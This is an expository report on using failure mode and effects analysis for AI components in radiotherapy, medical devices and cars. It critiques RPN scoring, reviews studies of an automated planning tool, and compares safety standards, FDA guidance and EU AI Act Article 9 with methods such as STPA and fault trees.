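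| Faulty interpretation | Human error | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| Faulty interpretation | Faulty AI output | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| Faulty interpretation | Poor reading conditions | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Wrong treatment | Faulty prescription | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Wrong treatment decision | Miscommunication | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 | Low |
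| Wrong treatment | Treatment applied wrongly | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 | Low |

An RPN threshold of 100 selects the non-robust model and three of the seven rows with S = 10. A severity gate at S = 9 selects all seven of those rows but misses the non-robust model, which has the highest RPN and a severity of 8. A clinic that used only the gate would review how physicians handle faulty AI output, but not the model that produces it. Using both rules selects all eight rows.

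The severity of 8 is hard to justify, because Mercolli and colleagues say the model could miss tumours and lead physicians to a wrong treatment decision, and they rate wrong treatment decisions 10. If they had scored the model's row by its worst effect on the patient, its RPN would be 300 and the gate would catch it.

The occurrence (O) scores also conflict. The three causes of a faulty model prediction have scores of 1, 2 and 3, which together correspond to about 0.08% of cases on the TG-100 scale. The row in which a faulty output misleads the physician has a score of 6, or about 0.5%, even though a faulty output cannot mislead physicians more often than it occurs. A score of 4 would cover 0.08% and lower that row's RPN from 120 to 80, below the threshold.

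Mercolli and colleagues recommend more training for clinicians, a second signature on decisions and enough time to interpret the data. These are sensible recommendations, since a clinic usually can't alter a vendor's model. They also claim that a clinic can always fit an AI system into its workflow, however unreliable the model is. That is safe only if physicians catch the model's errors, which Mercolli and colleagues assume in their worksheet without testing it.

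### Seven years of analyses of one planning tool

The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs and plans radiotherapy automatically. Its developers intend it for clinics with few specialists.

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, analysed an early version of an automated treatment planning system for cervical cancer. The system located the pelvic bones by matching each scan to a library of outlined scans, so it was automated but not strictly a learned component. The team identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes, and three physicists scored each cause separately.

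The highest-scoring failure was an error in locating the isocentre, the point on which the machine centres its beams. The software locates it from markers on the patient's body, and other objects in the scan, such as wires, can cause errors. This failure had S = 9, O = 7 and D = 8, for an RPN of 504. The developers use a second algorithm that searches for the markers in a different way and sends the plan to a person if the two results disagree. The team lowered D to 5 and the RPN to 315 to account for that check and a guided manual check.

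The team forecast that the added checks would cut the average RPN across the whole worksheet from 91 to 68, and the number of rows with an RPN of 200 or above from 15 to 7. It rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, then assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of the failures, respectively, would still get past it.

Kisling and colleagues also separately examined the 22 rows with a severity of 9 or 10, much as a severity gate requires. The table shows where those rows fall with the added checks in place.

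| Severity | Rows | RPN 200 or more | RPN 100 to 199 | RPN under 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The team's cut-off for higher risk was an RPN of 200, which selects only three of the 22. A cut-off of 100 would still exclude 12, including six of the eight with S = 10. In one of those six, staff enter the wrong patient's name or number at the scan (O = 1, D = 9, RPN 90). A D of 9 means later steps would miss about one in five of these mistakes, so the low rank depends on staff making them no more than about once in 10,000 scans.

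The occurrence scores for software errors had better support, because the team had run the tool on about 500 scans. An error that appeared twice got an O of 6. For errors that never appeared, the team estimated O from experience. Six of the severe rows describe algorithm errors with O = 1, a rate of 0.01%, but 500 scans without an error can rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Inspecting the code could provide the missing evidence for the simple steps among these, such as copying the prescription into the plan, but not for a neural network that outlines organs.

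Nealon, Balter and colleagues later studied the tool's full workflow in *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*. They found 290 possible failure modes, 126 of them unique to automation (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*). The largest group came from the steps in which people edit, review and upload the outlines (*Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*). The team responded by changing the interface, the checks and the user training (*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*), and the average and maximum RPNs fell. Nealon, Court and colleagues also used the results to write a checklist for people who review automatic plans (2022, *Development and validation of a checklist*).

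### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Both analyses treated human review as a main defence. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested how well such review works on a prototype of the tool for prostate cancer. The user enters the dose and the margin, a rim of tissue that the plan adds around the target to allow for movement and imprecise positioning. The researchers made plans for 20 patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both for five of them. Five physicists then reviewed the plans in their usual way, without seeing the form that held the entries.

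The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two of the five never checked them and missed every error, while the other three found every planted error but also flagged 37% to 87% of the correct plans. Margins are hard to measure in three dimensions, and different planning programs draw them slightly differently. Neither a label that marked the margin as non-standard nor an extra reference outline made the reviews more accurate.

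The missed errors could matter to patients. With the wrong margin, the median dose that covered 98% of the correctly drawn lymph-node target fell from 44.9 to 41.8 gray, below the required 44.65 gray.

These results suggest that the 2019 detection scores were too low. Kisling and colleagues gave D = 7 to a prescription that the physician forgot to change from its default. If reviewers miss 20% of wrong prescriptions, D should be 9 on the same scale. That would raise the row's RPN from 252 to 324 and move it from fifth place to first. The comparison is rough, since the 2026 test used a different cancer, five physicists from one institution and five faulty plans, but the test measured detection rather than relying on consensus, as the 2019 score did.

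The developers are now changing the interface so that each clinic can set default margins and users see a warning when they depart from them. This makes a wrong entry less likely, so it should lower O as well as D. Court and colleagues have not yet tested whether the change works.

### Language models as aids to the analysis

Language models can suggest failures that an FMEA team hasn't thought of. Nair and colleagues used them to look for failure modes of the Radiation Planning Assistant that the two earlier analyses had missed. Team members chose among four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wrote their own prompts. Some also gave the model the user manual.

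The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and judged the remaining 79 (42%) new and interpretable. The experts then scored these by consensus without seeing the models' scores. Most were minor. The average RPN was 36, and only three exceeded 125, a threshold from the earlier work. The table shows those three and the three rows in the top ten with S = 9. The Action Priority ratings are again an addition.

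| New failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User skips a quality check, assuming the tool has done it | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 | High |
| Staff silently leave responsibility to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 | High |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 | Medium |
| Users have the wrong permissions | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 | High |
| Someone who is not an oncologist accepts a prescription | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 | High |
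| Staff do not fully understand procedures or training | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 | High |

The threshold selects the first three rows and a gate at S = 9 selects the last three, so no row meets both rules. Action Priority does better here than with the missed pedestrian in the braking example, because these severe failures have occurrence scores of 5 or more.

Two groups of clinical users in South Africa reviewed the top ten failure modes. They agreed that staff who believed the tool had already checked everything might become complacent, but said their own procedures made the top three less likely. They had not seen most of the ten in practice.

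The models were poor at scoring. Their average RPN was 110, compared with the experts' 36, mainly because they gave higher scores for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and detection (5.4 against 2.8). The team inflated this gap slightly by keeping the higher RPN whenever two models proposed the same failure. The ranking is stronger evidence of poor scoring. The models and the experts agreed on which of two failure modes had the higher RPN about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement.

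The study also can't show that the models found failures that people would have missed, because it had no comparison group of experts who spent the same time on a fresh search without a model. The top-ranked failure closely resembles one in Nealon and colleagues' list, "necessary physics QA not performed", but Nair and colleagues count it as new because its cause differs. They didn't standardise the prompts or settings, so nobody can tell which approach worked best. The results support using a language model to suggest failures, with people deciding which to keep and how to score them.

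Other researchers have trained models to predict the scores directly. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* describes one attempt that used 1,532 recorded failures, as well as attempts in construction and food supply. Such models can make scoring faster and more consistent, but those trained on scores that experts assigned will also learn the experts' mistakes.

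### Smaller and broader analyses

A short worksheet can lead to useful changes even when all its scores are low. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* (2025) lists four failure modes of AI software that a radiotherapy clinic uses to outline organs. Their RPNs range from 9 to 24 and their severities are 3 or 4, so neither a threshold of 100 nor a severity gate would select any of them. The clinic still wrote two checklists in response. Its severity of 4 for a wrongly outlined organ looks low compared with the 8 that Mercolli and colleagues gave to faulty model output.

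*Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* examines the steps around such software. Automating those steps so that staff no longer had to click anything reduced eight failure modes. Seven of the eight had a severity of at least 7, but only two had an RPN above 125.

In *TAI-PRM*, Vyhmeister and Castane (2024) extend FMEA beyond physical safety. Their framework for trustworthy AI in manufacturing adds 11 families of failure, including failures of privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. They applied it in a European project with several manufacturers. In one of their examples, the training images omit accessories that people wear, so a system may not recognise someone wearing them as a person.

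To compare components, they weight the RPN of each failure mode by its share of the component's failures and add the results. This can hide a rare but fatal failure. Suppose a fatal failure mode has an RPN of 90 and accounts for 1% of failures, while a nuisance failure mode has an RPN of 60 and accounts for the other 99%. The fatal mode then contributes only 0.9 of the component's total of 60.3.

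*Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) analyses the handling of health data rather than a learned model. Its scores come from expert consultation and a review of more than 100 studies. Unauthorised access to clinical data scores about 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 6 for detection, giving an RPN of 432. Data corruption scores about 8, 6 and 8, giving 384. A hospital could use the paper's list of failures to find causes of bad input to a clinical model, but it would need its own occurrence and detection scores because the published ones describe health systems in general.

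### Would another team get the same results?

In the best-known test of reproducibility, a 2009 study that did not involve AI, two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into the same five main steps but listed different failures and gave them very different RPNs. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, the teams failed to reach similar conclusions about what could go wrong and how severe it would be.

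Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' worksheets with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with those in the incident reports. That is weak evidence against the scores, because the sample was small and staff report only a fraction of incidents. Not listing omitted doses is a clearer failure, because checking the hospital's own records would have revealed them.

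Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap in lung radiotherapy. Their 36 failure modes did not cover 13 of 38 reported incidents, though nine of those 13 were delays or scheduling problems. The team added four failure modes after reading the reports.

The team's ranking also depended heavily on the sorting rule. Coaching patients to control their breathing when they did not need it had the highest RPN (400, with S = 5), while treating the wrong patient had an RPN of 40. When the team sorted by severity first, treating the wrong patient moved into the top four and the coaching error dropped out of the top ten.

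Teams agree least about detection scores. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, had nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres score 63 failure modes in a workflow without AI. Discussion brought their severity and occurrence scores closer together, but they still disagreed about detection, partly because their centres use different equipment and checks. Teams scoring AI systems are likely to disagree in the same way, since the value of a human check varies between clinics.

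Rangel and colleagues also compared two selection rules, using the highest severity score that any physicist gave, the lowest occurrence score and the average detection score. Action Priority selected seven failure modes. The usual radiotherapy rule, which takes the top quarter by RPN and everything with S of at least 8, selected the same seven and 23 more. Rangel and colleagues favour Action Priority because it is simpler and leaves less to do. But Action Priority selected only one of the 12 failure modes with S = 9. The 11 it left out included a collision between the machine and a patient, and a failure to recalculate the machine's output after a change from 30 treatment sessions to eight. Using the lowest occurrence score helped to lower the priority of these 11, so the shorter list depended partly on the most optimistic estimate among nine physicists of how often each failure occurs.

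Researchers can't reliably pool published scores. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 475 high-risk failure modes with risk priority numbers, but warns against analysing the numbers because the studies used different scales and scoring methods. For *A multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, eight European centres scored the same workflow, but it was hypothetical, so they could score only what they expected to happen.

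### Problems found and harm prevented

The evidence that these analyses help teams find problems is fairly good. The studies of the Radiation Planning Assistant alone identified hundreds of failure modes, and the developers added automatic checks, simplified the interface and wrote a checklist. It is harder to know how many of these problems the developers would have found anyway, because no team worked on the same tool without FMEA for comparison.

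There is much less evidence that harm fell. No published study seems to have shown that an FMEA of an AI system reduced injuries. Studies usually measure success by a lower RPN, which the team that made the changes also calculates. Outside AI, Waseem and colleagues cite a study of needle injuries in a dental clinic with 37 staff, where the injury rate fell from 21.6% to 5.4% (roughly eight people to two) after an FMEA. The study had no comparison clinic, and with so few people, chance could explain part of the fall.

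Serious harm is too rare for most clinics to measure a change in its rate. Gilmore and Rowbottom's centre treated 750 lung patients in two years and recorded four minor radiation incidents and none more severe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that incident rate at the usual 5% significance level, the centre would need about 8,800 patients before the change and as many after it. Treating each group would take more than 20 years at the centre's current pace.

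Court and colleagues' experiment showed that planting errors gives an answer much sooner. Once the new default margins are in place, the same researchers could count how often users enter a wrong margin and how often reviewers catch it, and compare both rates with those for the old interface. This would measure two of the steps that lead to injuries, though not the injuries themselves.

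## What do safety standards and regulators require?

No major safety standard or law for AI in cars or medical devices explicitly requires an FMEA of a learned component. Most require a systematic risk analysis but let the manufacturer choose the technique. None has a general rule like the gate at severity 9 or 10, although two rules for medical software depend mainly on how badly a failure could hurt someone.

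Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the car industry, the strongest requirement to do an FMEA comes from contracts between car makers and their suppliers.

| Document | Subject | FMEA of a learned component | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in car electronics | Recommends this type of analysis, but has no version for learned components | One of three grades that set the required rigour |
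| ISO 21448 | Car functions that work as designed but are insufficient | Permits it | Any possible injury needs evaluation unless people can easily avoid it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in cars | Requires a safety analysis and permits FMEA | Comes from the analysis of the whole vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Permits it as evidence | The maker defends its own limit |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions generally | Mentions it for the development process | No rule |
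| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Permits it | Combined with the probability of harm |
| FDA guidance | US medical devices | Permits it | Possible death or serious injury means fuller documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk AI systems | Permits it | Combined with the probability of harm |

### How ISO 26262 sets integrity levels

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers start with the behaviour of the whole car, such as failing to brake, and grade each hazard in each driving situation on three scales:

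- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (the situation is almost inconceivable) to E4 (it is common).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it).

If any grade is zero, the hazard needs no integrity level. Otherwise the engineers read an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a table. The levels run from A to D, and D imposes the strictest requirements. For a hazard of the highest severity, S3, the table gives these results:

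| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Three of the 12 combinations have this result. A potentially fatal hazard can receive any result from QM to D, so severity does not override the other grades in ISO 26262 either.

The part's failure rate does not affect the level. Exposure measures how often the driving situation arises. Suppose a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic, a hazard graded S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If a driver is watching the road and can usually brake in time, controllability is C2 and the level is C. If the car has no driver, controllability is C3 and the level is D, even with the same pedestrian detector.

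Detection does not affect the ASIL either. Controllability concerns what the driver and other people can do once the car misbehaves, so a runtime monitor does not change it. The plausibility check on the wheel-speed sensor lowered the RPN, but it would not lower the ASIL of the hazard. The ASIL determines how good the controls have to be, so if a planned control could lower it, that control would weaken the requirements on itself.

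Detection matters when engineers try to meet the level. At level D, faults that lead directly to the hazard and that no safety mechanism covers should make up at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. Neither target covers a detector that misses someone in dark clothes when its hardware has no fault.

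ISO 26262 highly recommends inductive analysis for system and hardware designs at all four levels. Inductive analysis works from faults to their effects, and the standard gives FMEA as an example. A team that uses a method the standard doesn't recommend has to justify it. However, the standard was not written for learned components. Torc cites Salay and colleagues, who found gaps in the standard's software process and proposed new requirements to fill them.

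### When the car works as designed

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. Engineers grade severity and controllability much as they do under ISO 26262, but they do not derive an integrity level. If the hazard could injure someone and people cannot easily avoid it, engineers look for the conditions that trigger it, improve the function or restrict its use, and show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. They must therefore evaluate a severe hazard, but whether its risk is acceptable can still depend on how rarely it occurs.

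An annex to ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse the offline training of machine-learning algorithms. Torc reports that engineers are also supposed to look for weaknesses in the specification of the learning task and in the measurement data. A process FMEA could cover much of this analysis, though the standard does not prescribe one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both standards for AI. It also covers uses outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The maker must instead build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough.

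ISO/PAS 8800 has separate chapters on data and safety analysis. The data chapter includes a safety analysis of the dataset, where failures such as missing night images naturally belong. The safety-analysis chapter concentrates on insufficiencies in the AI system and covers analysis techniques and analysis based on test results. One annex contains a worked example of STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control.

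Hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope because ISO treats them as part of the safety work on the whole vehicle. This supports taking severity from the system-level analysis, and it means a worksheet for the detector cannot satisfy the standards by itself.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance before it has a full standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Registration is an early step, so makers will have to work with the 2024 specification for some time.

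UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also built around a safety case, which is an argument supported by evidence. An FMEA can supply part of that evidence. According to Torc, the standard's requirements for machine learning include acceptable training and test data, tolerance of variation in the data, and testing that follows best practice. UL 4600 sets no universal pass mark for safety, so the maker has to justify the risk it accepts, including the risk from rare fatal failures.

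### Guidance for AI in any industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes closest to recommending the kind of analysis that Torc developed. According to Torc, it lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods for modelling faults. It is an ISO technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. Teams can use this classification before an FMEA begins to check whether the usual evidence for occurrence and detection scores is available. A large neural network that interprets street scenes is unlikely to belong in Class I.

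A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in spring 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says existing cross-industry standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI harder for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help design safety functions. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

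### Why an RPN does not satisfy ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The 2019 edition has no detection score, so catching a failure lowers the risk only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Suppose a model that helps to read scans misses one tumour in 100. The radiologist also misses one in ten of those, and half of the resulting delays seriously harm the patient. The probability of serious harm is

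0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000 patients with a tumour. On the TG-100 scales, the model's failure has O = 7 and D = 7. If the team gives it a severity of 8, the RPN is 392. That number does not reveal the probability of harm, and it would be the same if a delay harmed one patient in 100 instead of one in two. The maker can still use the FMEA, but it has to replace the scores with estimated rates and add the step from an undetected failure to an injury.

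An FMEA can also miss hazards that ISO 14971 covers, because the standard applies to normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as to faults. For example, a model could correctly mark a suspicious spot that turns out to be harmless, and the patient could suffer complications from the biopsy. No part failed, so a worksheet organised by failure modes may have no row for this harm.

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must set them in advance and include criteria for cases where the probability of harm can't be estimated. The standard comes closest to a severity override in these cases, because the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and uses them to evaluate and control the risk.

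Under the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, makers classify software by assuming that it will fail and then considering whether controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable. If not, software that could contribute to a death or serious injury falls into Class C, which requires the most rigorous development. Makers can lower the class by adding an independent safeguard, but not by claiming that the model rarely fails.

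### Guidance for AI devices and the FDA's position

A 2023 guide from BSI and AAMI, a US medical-device association, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's risk process and adds hazards for makers to consider, such as biased data and users who trust the output too much.

Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, fits S, O and D scores into ISO 14971. Ranjith advises makers to describe the training data and its gaps, score the failures, add controls, and monitor the device by site and patient group after launch. Ranjith also recommends investigating any sustained 5% fall in performance. Monitoring by site is useful because an average can hide a decline at one hospital.

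The scoring advice is weaker. Ranjith converts an accuracy of 94% into a failure rate of about 6%, but that 6% combines missed tumours with false alarms, and neither is a rate of harm. Ranjith also gives AI failures detection scores of 6 to 10 because they are often silent, which raises their RPNs. The higher RPNs may draw attention to these failures, but an RPN is still not the risk estimate that ISO 14971 requires.

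Ranjith also claims that a well-documented FMEA leads to fewer questions and refusals from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, but cites no FDA document or data. The FDA does not require FMEA for AI devices. Since February 2026 its quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, a quality-management standard that requires a risk-management process but not FMEA. The FDA also recognises ISO 14971, which makers can use to support an application.

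Severity affects how much documentation the FDA expects. Its 2023 guidance on device software recommends enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers judge this before accounting for risk controls, so a physician's review or a runtime monitor does not reduce the recommended documentation. This resembles a severity gate, although it excludes far-fetched chains of events by requiring the risk to be probable.

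The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends managing risk across the product's whole life. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining, that includes the tests each new version must pass and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An FMEA could help identify which failure modes to reassess for each planned change. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach.

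### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to run a documented risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It evaluates them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and updates the evaluation with what it learns once the system is on the market. It must then remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give users the information they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

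The Act defines risk as ISO 14971 does, by the probability and severity of harm. It does not name an analysis technique or set a severity score that requires action. It requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider chose beforehand. An RPN threshold cannot replace these because it does not measure performance.

An FMEA that covers only physical safety would also be incomplete, because Article 9 covers fundamental rights. A model that wrongly rejects job applicants from one ethnic group causes no physical injury, so a severity scale with death as its highest level might give this failure a low score. The provider needs a separate scale for harm to fundamental rights.

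The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 now applies from two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
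| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Medical-device makers can build the AI Act's requirements into their existing risk process instead of running a second one. The European Union has set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how to do this.

Cars are in Section B of Annex I instead, so Article 9 does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. The European Union expects the laws for Section B products to include corresponding requirements eventually. The amendment moved machinery into Section B too, and equivalent rules for high-risk AI in machines should apply by 2 August 2028. Some summaries, including one in the National Law Review, still list machinery alongside medical devices.

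Most systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as their design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider that retrains a model after the relevant date therefore has to decide whether retraining changed the design significantly. A worksheet that shows which failure modes, controls and operating conditions have changed would help justify that decision.

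## What does the method miss, and what do other analyses add?

Most of the standards let a maker use another technique instead of FMEA, and makers have good reason to use more than one. FMEA starts from parts or steps, considers their failures one at a time, and relies on the team to think of them. It can therefore miss harm from several failures together, or from parts that all work as specified.

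### Harm without a failed part

Suppose a hospital uses a model to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reads patients' vital signs and blood results, and its software sends an alert to the phone of the doctor on duty. The specification allows two alerts an hour from each ward and requires delivery within a minute. A doctor needs about ten minutes to examine a patient, so one doctor can deal with six alerts an hour. By day, each doctor covers one ward. At night, one doctor covers four. (The figures are illustrative.)

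If all four wards produce alerts at the permitted rate, the doctor receives eight an hour and can deal with six. After four hours, eight alerts are waiting, and a patient whose alert arrives then waits about 80 minutes. That patient may die even though the alert is correct and on time, the doctor is working at a normal speed, and the rota follows the hospital's rules.

A process FMEA could include the row "doctor responds late". But the team would see the danger only if someone compared the alert rate with the night rota, and nothing in the worksheet prompts that comparison. The team might also wrongly blame inattention and add a reminder, which would give the doctor even more messages to read. The row for sepsis cases the model misses could make the problem worse too, because an obvious remedy is to make the model more sensitive, which usually produces more alerts.

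Analysts also trace effects along the connections in their diagrams, so they can miss harm that spreads in other ways. Shefa and Topcu give the example of electricity substations designed to operate independently in separate regions. When one shuts down, its load shifts to its neighbours, which can overload and fail in turn. An analyst who treated the substations as unconnected would record only a local power cut and miss the widespread blackout.

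Analyzing one failure at a time keeps the work manageable but can miss dangerous combinations. The 86 failure modes that NHTSA's report lists for a brake system make 3,655 pairs and 102,340 groups of three, far too many to discuss. The military procedure's exception for hidden failures covers some of the dangerous pairs, but only those in which the first failure gives no sign.

The list of failures also depends on who does the analysis and what they can foresee. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends the method for AI because it is easy to use early in a project, but warns that the team's expertise limits the quality of the analysis. When one radiotherapy team updated its FMEA after a year of treatments, it found several failures it had not anticipated, and some of its original concerns turned out not to apply.

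### STPA on the sepsis alert

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the 2000s, analysts start from the harm and work out how the people and software in control could let it happen. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA because many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. Guides divide the method into three, four or five steps, but the order is the same.

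The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent. In the hospital, the main loss is the death of a patient whose sepsis went untreated. Another is harm to patients the doctor had no time to see. The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a patient with sepsis waits more than an hour for treatment.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers assign doctors to wards and decide how sensitive the model should be. The software directs the doctor's attention by sending alerts, and the doctor orders treatment for the patient. Feedback travels the other way, as the model receives the patient's vital signs and the doctor marks each alert as seen. The diagram shows a gap in this feedback, because nobody tells the managers how long alerts are waiting, and the software sends new alerts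 regardless of how many are already in the queue.

For each control action, the team then asks what happens if the controller does not take it, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Any of these cases that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken wrongly | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
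| Managers assign doctors to wards | A ward has no doctor | One doctor gets four busy wards | Managers add a doctor only after a queue has formed | Extra cover ends while alerts are still frequent |
| Software sends an alert | A patient with sepsis causes no alert | The alert goes to a doctor who already has eight waiting | The alert arrives after the patient has collapsed | The alert leaves the screen before the doctor reads it |
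| Doctor orders treatment | A patient with sepsis gets none | A patient without sepsis gets antibiotics | Treatment begins after more than an hour | Treatment ends before the infection has cleared |

The overload appears in the first two rows, and neither entry requires a broken part.

Finally, the team works out why each unsafe control action could occur. The STPA term for these explanations is "loss scenarios." The doctor might order treatment late because the phone lists alerts in order of arrival, which puts the sickest patient eighth. Managers might leave one doctor on four wards because their monthly report covers the model's accuracy but not the waiting times.

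Each scenario should lead to a testable requirement. For example, if an urgent alert has waited 15 minutes, the software must send it to a second doctor. Because the second doctor may also have a queue, the team then adds this change to the diagram and repeats the analysis, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes.

STPA still depends on what the team thinks to include. A team that leaves managers out of its diagram, for example, will probably overlook the staff rota. STPA also takes a lot of expert time and does not estimate how likely a scenario is. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to a radiotherapy machine, calls STPA a hazard analysis, not a risk assessment. The analysts chose scenarios partly for their relevance to the department's recent experiences, so another hospital could not simply adopt their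 priorities.

### Fault trees and guide words

A fault tree also starts from an unwanted event, but it works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. In the hospital, sepsis could go untreated in two ways:

- the model misses it AND the nurses do not notice;
- the model sends an alert AND the doctor responds late AND no second doctor steps in.

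With probabilities for each event, the tree gives a total. Suppose that the model misses 10% of cases and nurses fail to notice 20% of those. Suppose also that the doctor responds late to 5% of correct alerts, and the second doctor fails to step in for 10% of the late ones. The chance that a case goes untreated is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0245

or about 2.5%. The second doctor is probably busy on the same nights as the first, however. If the second doctor fails to step in half the time, the total rises to about 4.3%. The AND makes the team ask whether the failures have a common cause, which separate rows of a worksheet do not.

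An FMEA gives no such total. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* reports that a radiotherapy department added fault trees to its FMEAs and identified further checks that made its treatments more robust. The combination is common in radiotherapy. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 11 studies used fault trees, nine of them alongside FMEA, and six used STPA.

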